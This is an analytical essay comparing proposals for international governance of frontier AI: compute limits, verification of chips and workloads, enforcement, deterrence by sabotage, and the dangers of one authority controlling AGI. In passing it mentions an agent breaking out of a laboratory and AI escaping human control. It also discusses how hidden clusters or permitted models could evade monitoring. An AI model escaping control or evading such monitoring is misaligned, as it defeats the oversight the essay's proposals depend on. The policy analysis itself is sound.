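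*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposes limits on the development and deployment of frontier AI that states can verify, report and have independently audited. Limits on development would apply before release, so they could cover models that a company uses only internally. The first half of the proposal, Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If so, the two countries have an assurance problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and audits matter more than penalties.

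An agency could also have the power to stop all AI developers at once. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends a conditional treaty. According to the paper's announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, states would pause AI development when their AI safety institutes determined that its risks had become unacceptable. This leaves the decision to people who test models professionally, although most of these institutes belong to governments that could pressure them. The draft treaty discussed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* would instead start with a ban on large-scale training, which an international body would enforce.

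### A shared laboratory

People who call for a CERN for AI mean very different things by it. Some want a public laboratory that trains its own frontier models, often so that Europe depends less on American companies. Others want a centre for safety research. The most ambitious version would merge the leading developers into one project and stop frontier work everywhere else.

Some campaigners for an AI treaty consider a public laboratory, a safety centre or a merger of AI projects a distraction, because they think the world lacks political will and enforcement, not research. They argue that a new public laboratory would probably start two or three generations of models behind the leading developers, who would carry on as before, so it would only add a competitor. A safety centre might make excellent discoveries, but no company would have to use them. A merger would restrain developers, but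 only because it includes a pause, and the campaigners would rather ask for the pause openly. They want states to agree on red lines, which are things nobody may build or do with AI, and then create an inspection agency to check compliance.

This criticism of the catch-up laboratory is convincing. Europe may have good economic reasons to build one, but doing so would not limit what anyone else does. The criticism is less fair to safety research. Every way of measuring models has serious weaknesses, so inspectors using today's methods could enforce a red line only roughly. A joint laboratory that developed better tests, and trained people from many countries to use them, would do work that an inspection agency needs.

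The nuclear precedent doesn't support starting with the red lines, either. The IAEA opened eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It had experienced inspectors by the time the treaty gave it a much larger task. Governments could likewise create a small AI agency before they agree on what to forbid, and let it practise inspecting whatever they are willing to show it.

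### One international project

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that governments build AGI themselves through an international project. He models the project on Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, and calls it "Intelsat for AGI". The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work, and would eventually build superintelligence.

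MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes alliance, who already share secret intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making chips and could therefore put pressure on the United States. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, so that China is more likely to join later. He doesn't propose China as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse. He admits the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give anyone outside the United States a say.

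Countries that stay out can still be "in good standing" if they verifiably refrain from training above 10²⁷ operations without permission and don't attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the profits. Countries that are not in good standing would lose all trade related to AI. The shares would be as follows:

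| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| On sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

MacAskill would divide half of the 10% equally among countries and the other half by population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 1% of the profits unless it bought more.

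Votes are proportional to shares, so the United States could take ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). How much this restrains the United States depends on whether the total includes shares bought by companies, which carry no votes. If it does, the nine founders together have 67%, barely enough, so a major decision would need near-unanimity among them or support from other countries. If it doesn't, and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes and would need only the agreement of five other founders.

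Either way, the United States could block any major decision, and the draft treaty counts enforcement as major, so the other members could not vote to punish it without its consent. MacAskill relies on physical safeguards instead. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would require six founders. He doesn't say whether one country could use a shutdown switch by itself. If so, New Zealand might halt the whole project over an unrelated dispute, but requiring several countries to agree might take too long to stop a seizure of the project.

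MacAskill compares the project with three alternatives. A purely American government project would give one country, and possibly one leader, too much power. Private companies under regulation would keep racing each other, whereas a project with a monopoly could slow down at dangerous moments. He thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. A UN-led project would be more legitimate but harder to set up, and could get stuck in the Security Council. His main worries about the project he favors are bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power, and he calls his support tentative.

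The plan would start by speeding up AI. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project gets far enough ahead to slow down safely later. He would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for more control over its development. That trade is reasonable if the project gets its monopoly, but if China stayed out and responded by building faster, the world would have AGI sooner without gaining the time to pause. Belfield also proposes an American-led project with allies and private companies, but he would set up an inspection agency and the chip agreement alongside it, and leave agreements with adversaries until last.

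### A UN agency or convention

The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers led by Jerome Glenn, asked experts how the UN might govern AGI. In the study's main design, national governments would license AGI and a UN agency would certify their licensing procedures. The agency would also watch for signs of superintelligence. It could work with governments to intercept chip deliveries to serious repeat offenders. States would keep a good deal of freedom because the licensing system covers only non-military AGI.

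The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results of the survey, which ran for about six weeks at the end of 2023. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. They could see one another's comments and revise their own answers until the deadline. They rated five models of governance:

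| Model | Share who rated its effectiveness high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, businesses, academics and non-profits that uses narrow AI systems to apply its rules | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency that shares the work with the UN's telecommunications and development agencies and the World Trade Organization | 47% |
| AGI that nobody owns, emerging from many developers as the internet did | 45% |
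| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for AGI and for narrower AI | 41% |

The scores are weak evidence of which model is best. The organisers recruited the 229 participants through their own network, and even with a random sample of that size, each figure could easily be off by six points. Participants could also give high marks to several models. A UN agency and a system with hardly any central control scored almost the same, so the panel had not settled whether there should be a regime at all. The participants also answered before anyone had seen an agent break out of a laboratory.

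Respondents agreed more about particular features. When asked what the design of a UN agency should include, 70% gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to the ability to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules, and 57% gave the same marks to compliance with a possible UN convention. Only 29% rated software inside every AGI that would let officials audit it continuously that highly. The study also recommends that developers prove their system is safe and aligned with recognised values before they can get a licence. Nobody knows how to prove this about a system as capable as AGI, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly would in effect ban AGI.

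Putting the chips in a few supervised centres would be the most drastic of the five models. A company in California and a university in Kenya would have to apply to the same centre to use the best hardware, and their governments would no longer have any such hardware of their own. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear materials in 1946. Under its Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed the dangerous parts of the industry, but the Soviet Union rejected it. "Equal access" would also be difficult to define. If 100 member states each got 1% of the computing time, Malta would have as much as India. Dividing the time by population would take away most of what the United States uses today.

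A framework convention requires much less at the start. States first agree on a goal, a schedule of meetings and a way to add obligations, and they negotiate the obligations later. The Vienna Convention of 1985, which took this approach to protecting the ozone layer, set no limits on any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. A qualified majority of the protocol's members can also tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. An AI treaty would need such a rule to keep a compute limit up to date. States might hesitate to sign, though, if a majority could later vote to restrict their laboratories.

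### What states would give up

The designs ask for very different sacrifices:

| Design | Who builds frontier models | Who approves a large training run | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency with a chip agreement | Companies | National regulators, under common standards | Some secrecy, and the freedom to sell chips to anyone |
| Shared research laboratory | The laboratory, alongside companies | Nobody | Money |
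| Intelsat for AGI | The project's contractors | The project | Independent frontier development |
| UN agency that certifies licensing | Companies and governments | National regulators, with UN certification | Freedom to write its own licensing rules for civilian AGI |
| Supervised chip centres | Anyone with access to a centre | Whoever runs the centres | Its own stock of the best chips |

A regime could combine several of these institutions. An inspection agency and a shared safety laboratory would fit together easily, and a framework convention could create both. The chip centres and the Intelsat for AGI are harder to add later, because companies and governments would have to give up existing projects.

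### One application under two designs

Suppose a South Korean company wants to train a model with 2 × 10²⁷ operations, which is above the limit in both Belfield's design and MacAskill's. It would need about 640,000 chips of the kind assumed earlier for the compute limit, running for three months.

In the mature form of Belfield's design, the company tells the South Korean regulator before it starts what it expects the model to be able to do, how it will protect the weights, and how it will test the model. Outside assessors may comment on the plan. The regulator then decides whether to approve it, using standards that South Korea shares with the other members. The International AI Agency checks that the regulator is doing its job but has no vote on the application. The agency may well hear about the application, since Belfield expects national testing institutes to tell each other about such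 plans.

If the regulator refuses, the company has to change the plan or drop it. If the company trains the model anyway, the government can halt the run, penalise both the company and its data centre, and stop the company from acquiring more chips.

Enforcement is harder when a government wants the model as much as the company does and approves it in spite of the standards. The agency could then withdraw South Korea's certification, and the other parties to the Secure Chips Agreement would stop selling the country advanced chips. But the 640,000 chips would already be there, so the company could finish this model, and the embargo would only hinder the next one. South Korean companies also make much of the memory that AI chips need, so an embargo could hurt the countries that imposed it.

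Under MacAskill's design, the company applies to Intelsat for AGI, and South Korea's government can argue its case but doesn't make the decision. The draft treaty doesn't list approval of outside training runs as a major decision, so a simple majority would be enough, and the United States has one by itself. The company must also accept oversight to verify that it isn't giving the model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". Since the leading models of 2026 already do a growing share of AI research, a strict reading of that condition would rule out almost any new frontier model.

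If the project refuses and the company goes ahead with its government's support, the other members can punish South Korea only through a major decision. So the United States can refuse permission alone, but it needs at least five other founders to enforce the refusal. A country outside the project would risk losing its good standing, along with its access to the project's models, its share of the profits and its AI trade.

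The company would also be asking a competitor for permission. The project sells AI, divides the profits among its members and is supposed to have a monopoly on AGI, so it might turn down a safe model for commercial reasons. Belfield's agency wouldn't have this conflict, because it has no models to sell. MacAskill's project could reduce the problem by having a separate body review applications. Adding applications to the list of major decisions would give the other founders a real say.

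Neither design would require the company to apply if it found a way to train an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Belfield's proposal would still require the model to be tested before release, but the company could use it internally until then. The duty to apply should therefore also cover any model that passes a set capability test, however little computing power was used to train it.

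## How would limits be verified, enforced and lifted?

Whichever body refused the South Korean company's application, other governments would want proof that the company hadn't gone ahead anyway. They would need verification, which is a way for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. They would also need a way to respond to violations and a way to lift the limits once the danger had passed.

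In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a conditional ban led by the United States and China. The proposal is a useful test case because it includes a full draft treaty with deadlines and figures. The draft is strict because Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence built too soon would kill everyone. They admit that the political will for it doesn't exist, and they call their figures best guesses.

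### The limits on training

The draft sets its limits by training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The main ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open-weight model of late 2024, used about three times that limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale. There is a separate limit on further training because many of the old models have open weights, so states cannot recall them but can try to stop anyone from improving them much.

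Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. They set the limit low partly because better methods steadily increase what developers can achieve with the same compute.

A university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would have to show the treaty's technical body all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The university could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

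This is an extraordinary amount of control to give a rival. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, and the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships to meet them, but it didn't let Japan veto each new American ship.

### Gathering the chips

Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was among the best available in 2023. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

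Scher and colleagues chose 16 because of how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the limits:

| H100s | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips would therefore need two years to complete a banned run. But a large data centre that normally serves customers could finish one in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

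Under the draft, states would have 120 days to find and gather the chips. They would then update a register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues estimate that states would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100. They expect states to register the smallest clusters only in the second year, after the 120-day deadline.

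Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to their declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Such monitoring is practical for the few companies that dominate the market, though China is developing its own supply chain.

### Restrictions on research

If developers kept finding more efficient methods, the chip rules would eventually have to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research too. The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Governments would monitor some of this work and ban the rest, and the ban would extend to funding, teaching and publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues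 write that they are "not excited about the prospect of restricting research" but consider it necessary.

Officials would struggle to separate narrow research from general research. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from a 2017 paper on machine translation, which an official at the time might well have classed as a harmless application. Yet Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of seven.

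Secrecy rules of this kind have some precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even at a private company. The Supreme Court has never settled whether this violates freedom of speech.

To check the ban, the two leading powers would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This may be feasible because the leading AI companies employ only roughly 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods for finding secret projects, monitoring known organisations, checking declared chips, or stopping knowledge and equipment from spreading.

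### Inspections and the use of force

A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

However, the Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Negotiators should copy that rule more closely. Under the article as drafted, the United States and China would depend mainly on their own intelligence agencies to check each other, though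 a refusal to allow an inspection would itself be a warning.

If a member broke the rules, the Council could order more monitoring, make it give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. That member would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

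Countries that never joined would face the same threat of attack. Members would also refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The legal basis for attacking these countries is weak. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model isn't an armed attack. A promise among members not to retaliate would not bind a non-member they had bombed.

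### What the main checks can detect

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared chips are doing what their owners say, and that nobody has undeclared chips. A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever violation is harder to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden clusters, it will hide a cluster and have a 60% chance of escaping detection.

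The sizes in this table come from ratings by Scher and colleagues of how well each method would work between countries:

| Method | What it can reveal | Smallest cluster for which it is very useful | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and sales records | Chips missing from a declaration | 16 H100s | Many records exist, but states must collect and compare them |
| Inspection on site | Whether a building contains AI chips | 100 | Ready, if the host allows access |
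| Satellite and aerial images | Large buildings, substations and waste heat | 10,000 | Already in use |
| Power monitoring | Unexplained use of electricity | 10,000 | Ready where the data are available |
| Whistleblowers | Almost any violation | 16 | Could start soon |
| Checks on what chips compute | Banned work at a known site | Only works at known sites | Mostly needs more research |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, whereas several small data centres may be able to work together as one large one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would add checks on buyers and a record of every transfer, so that an auditor could trace a chip from the factory to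 its current owner.

Some of the AI chips already sold would be hard to trace, which makes a strict limit on computation much harder to verify than a loose one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. They could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, 10,000 of them (1%) could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. The same 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷, the limit in MacAskill's proposal.

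Satellites and electricity records are good at finding very large sites. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and its transmission lines show up even in public satellite images. These methods cannot reveal what the chips are computing, and an aluminium smelter may use just as much power, so inspectors have to visit. They could start immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras and seals like those the IAEA uses at nuclear sites.

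Whistleblowers can report things that no camera would record, such as a false entry in a training log. Provisions for them are easy to add to a treaty because they require a safe way to report and protection from punishment rather than new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and a secret project of that size would have many people who might talk. Scher and colleagues propose offering whistleblowers and their families asylum. But a government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the number of people who know about a project. Interviews have the same weakness because they work only if someone is unable or unwilling to lie.

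### Checking what the chips are doing

At a declared site, an inspector mainly needs to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. Researchers have proposed several methods:

- The chip could keep a secure record of its own work. Some chips already have security features that would help, but Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could break the current versions.
- A device on the network could record the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors could compare it with what the owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such a device, but only as a schematic design.
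- Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work and see whether they got the same result. They would need a computer that both sides trusted not to leak the model, which nobody has yet built for this purpose.
- Sensors could measure the electricity that a chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) draws on measurements from an Nvidia H200, including some in which the chip was secretly training while it was supposed to be answering requests. A laboratory test on one type of chip is still far from a data centre whose owner is trying to deceive the sensors.
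- Engineers could limit how fast groups of chips exchange data with the outside. Sending text to customers takes little capacity, but training one model across several groups takes a great deal. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

The limit on data exchange works only while training needs fast connections, which is one reason the draft bans research into training across scattered sites.

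Verification also has to keep foreign inspectors from copying a company's model weights. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests inside a secured computer that releases only a little information, such as whether the model passed. This would protect the company, but an inspector who receives only a "pass" is unlikely to notice anything the test's designers did not foresee.

Progress has been slow. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they studied first needed years of research. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated two of the main approaches as needing research and development: cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and a tamper-proof processor that monitors the chip. Part of the reason is low funding, as the grants that Baker and colleagues list total a few million dollars a year.

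A treaty signed soon would therefore rely on people with continuous access to the buildings. The United States already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Where inspectors couldn't tell what chips were doing, Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch them off. This rule is clear, but it could cut off millions of people who depend on those chips for permitted services.

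### The violations that are hardest to detect

A small team working on a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, so there would be no large building or unusual electricity bill for anyone to notice. Small clusters are also hard to find, and a government-backed project is harder still, because the national officials who should be searching for it may be protecting it. Hiding a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult, but *How to Catch a GPU* does not completely rule it out.

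The draft's most serious gap is that permitted models could do banned research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves, so monitoring new training was enough. That is harder to assume now that AI does a growing share of AI research. A data centre running one of today's models might look legal while the model searched for better training methods. To catch this, inspectors would have to examine what people asked the model to do, which is much more intrusive than measuring electricity. Scher and colleagues foresaw that delay would make monitoring harder or impossible.

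### Sanctions and shared control of hardware

Sanctions are the most familiar way to enforce a treaty, but they are slow. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, but Iran did not accept comprehensive limits until 2015. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite sanctions that also began in 2006. 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about four months. The threat of sanctions may deter a government from starting a run, but sanctions will rarely stop one already under way. A chip embargo has the same problem, as in the South Korean example.

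Shared control of the hardware would be much faster. Scher and colleagues left it out of their main draft but describe three versions. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres to shut them down permanently. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them. Or states could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, want licences on chips as part of a global "pause button".

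As with the switches in MacAskill's project, it is hard to decide how many countries must agree to a shutdown. Here the violator might be one of them, and it would refuse. Expiring licences avoid this because the violator needs the other countries' approval to continue, but any of those countries could then cause a shutdown by withholding approval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has built a prototype of shared control over training runs. Engineers would also have to decide what happens if a country doesn't answer a request.

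### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will break a treaty unless it is backed by the threat of force. It proposes relying on a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain a monopoly through superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project.

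They argue that a rival has reason to intervene whether or not the leading state keeps control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it might let that state dominate everyone else. Large data centres are also easy to find and hard to defend. The rival would begin with spying and secret sabotage, move to open cyberattacks if those failed, and use missiles only if nothing else worked. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and would not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff.

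Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists and that states should make it safer. They recommend agreeing on the response to each provocation, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They also mention joint off-switches. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will give states a reason to accept verification.

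The scheme would not need a signed treaty, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that it is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. If China could sabotage American projects but the United States could not sabotage Chinese ones, the threat would restrain only the United States. States that could neither monitor nor disrupt other states' projects would have no protection.

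*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if laboratories became very good at resisting hackers and spies, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and relying on them would be dangerously unstable. Better security for model weights, which is desirable for other reasons, could therefore make war more likely.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because governments have no agreed sign, as recognisable as a nuclear launch, that an AI project has become intolerable. Training runs often fail for ordinary technical reasons, so a government might mistake a fault for sabotage and retaliate. Destroying a data centre also leaves its researchers and their knowledge intact, so the work might continue in greater secrecy, as Iraq's nuclear programme did after Israel attacked its reactor in 1981.

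MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning about how rivals may behave than as a method of enforcement. The draft treaty also ultimately relies on the threat of force, but it at least lists the banned activities in advance and, except in emergencies, provides for explanations, inspections and sanctions first.

### Ending the limits

The draft treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when researchers have been solving safety problems for years, experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. But they leave the details open. Raising the limits would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep them in place indefinitely.

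*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them stated which achievement would end the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with how a dissatisfied member could leave, and some important members did. Japan's notice ended the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members don't recognise that withdrawal.

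Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit by four criteria. A condition should be accurate, so that states meet it only when the danger has really fallen. Everyone should be able to verify it. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving a member some way out if its view of the risks changes. And it should have worked in earlier treaties. He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His ratings for five of the options are:

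| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events, cited by a member that leaves | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

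A fixed date for lifting limits is easy to check, but the danger might be just as great when it arrives. A lack of incidents would mostly show that the permitted models were safe, and would be little evidence about stronger ones. Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but experts don't yet agree on how much would be enough.

Finke therefore recommends setting a five-year limit first and working out the exit conditions while it is in force. A new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. These conditions would need the member states' approval. If the states couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

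This is more realistic than asking negotiators to define safe superintelligence now. But a state that wanted to be free of the limit could reject every condition, refuse the extension and wait for the treaty to expire. Meanwhile, its companies could buy chips and prepare a huge training run for the day after. Extending the treaty automatically unless members jointly decided to end it would remove the incentive to wait, but it would also make some states less willing to sign.

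### How much notice a state should give before leaving

Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtaining enough chips for a training run at the limit and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave notice on the day work began would be free to respond by the time the data centre opened. With the 12 months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would remain bound for another eight months.

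Four months' notice for withdrawal is fairly short. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which it falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods. He would remove the right to withdraw altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

Scher and colleagues chose a longer period, 12 months, because they worry more about the country that leaves. During that time, the country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment to make more. Four months might not be enough to do this under supervision. The country could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

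Finke also assumes a limit so high that reaching it takes a whole frontier data centre. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, an outsider with 1,000 H100s could catch up in 12 days without building anything new, so even four months' notice would be too long. At a higher limit, members who tracked chips well could have months of warning before an outsider started building, which would let them give each other more notice.

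## What are the dangers of a single authority over advanced AI?

A body that could stop every country from building advanced AI would be very powerful even if it only inspected data centres. If it also built the most capable AI, as in MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, it might end up ruling everyone else. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026).

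### From AI project to world government

Somebody in an AGI project has to decide what the AI should do when its written principles are unclear, and whether to change those principles. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the project's governing board to make the final decision by default. If the AI is obedient, the board controls it and every later system it helps to build. If AI research sped up enough, AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, and the board would have an enormous advantage over every outside government. It might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The board could share its power, for example by publishing the AI's weights, but nobody could force it to.

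Until then, others could stop the project. A company is the easiest to stop, because its own government can watch it and has far more physical force. A government's project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got a copy of the weights. A multinational project would be harder for outsiders to restrain, because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and it could include the entire chip supply chain.

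Outsiders might also act too early. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that rivals may take extreme preventive action against a project they believe is a severe threat, even if they are wrong.

MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a multinational project, because its members could restrain each other. In a very simple model from a footnote in the LessWrong version, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If n countries must cooperate to do so, the chance is 0.2ⁿ, or 4% for two countries and 0.16% for four.

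This assumes that each leader's chance of wanting an autocracy is independent of the others'. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a worldwide crisis that raises every leader's chance to 80%, while the overall average stays at 20%. The chance that all four want an autocracy is then about 4%, roughly 25 times as high as in the independent case. The number n can also be smaller than the number of members. In MacAskill's design, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, and a government with soldiers around a data centre may be able to act without the other members' votes.

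They would limit control to a coalition of democracies, partly because the United States would probably refuse a global democracy. They also argue that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a far larger gain than going from 100 million to all 8 billion, only an 80-fold increase, but the billions of people left out are unlikely to be persuaded.

MacAskill presents all this as work in progress on a line of research he doesn't plan to pursue. Forethought calls the picture of a takeover speculative and the policy conclusions "weakly held", though it considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely. A multinational project looks better if a world government is a serious possibility, but other considerations could outweigh this. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about such a project. He now gives more weight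 to the possibilities that an intelligence explosion would be muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI safe.

### Capture, permanence and shared mistakes

A central body could do harm without ruling the world. One member could take it over by controlling its buildings, budget or senior appointments. Staff could also abuse their positions to favour someone when training a model or writing an inspection report. In 2021 the World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking after investigators found that staff had improperly altered data for countries including China and Saudi Arabia. A similar change to an AI inspection report might let a government continue a forbidden project.

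Bad governments today face pressure from outside. East Germans could see on television how West Germans lived, and millions had left by the time the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. People living under a world authority would have no other country to compare it with or flee to. A dictator's death can also bring change. Within months of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners. An AI that enforced a founder's rules would not die, and it could build successors with the same instructions.

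A single authority could also spread one mistake everywhere. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, while computers with other security software kept working. If the authority required every advanced model to use the same safety method, a flaw in that method would affect all of them.

However, variety is safer only if the world can survive individual failures. Suppose five developers use different safety methods, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing disastrously. The chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is 41%. Five developers are therefore much safer than one if the other four can contain the damage from a failure, but one is safer if a single failure is enough to destroy everyone. This gives people who fear loss of control a better argument for centralisation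 than people who mainly fear tyranny.

Another danger is that the surveillance needed for enforcement could outlast its purpose. As training methods improved, the authority would have to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips, including those in universities and small companies, and perhaps also what people asked existing models to do.

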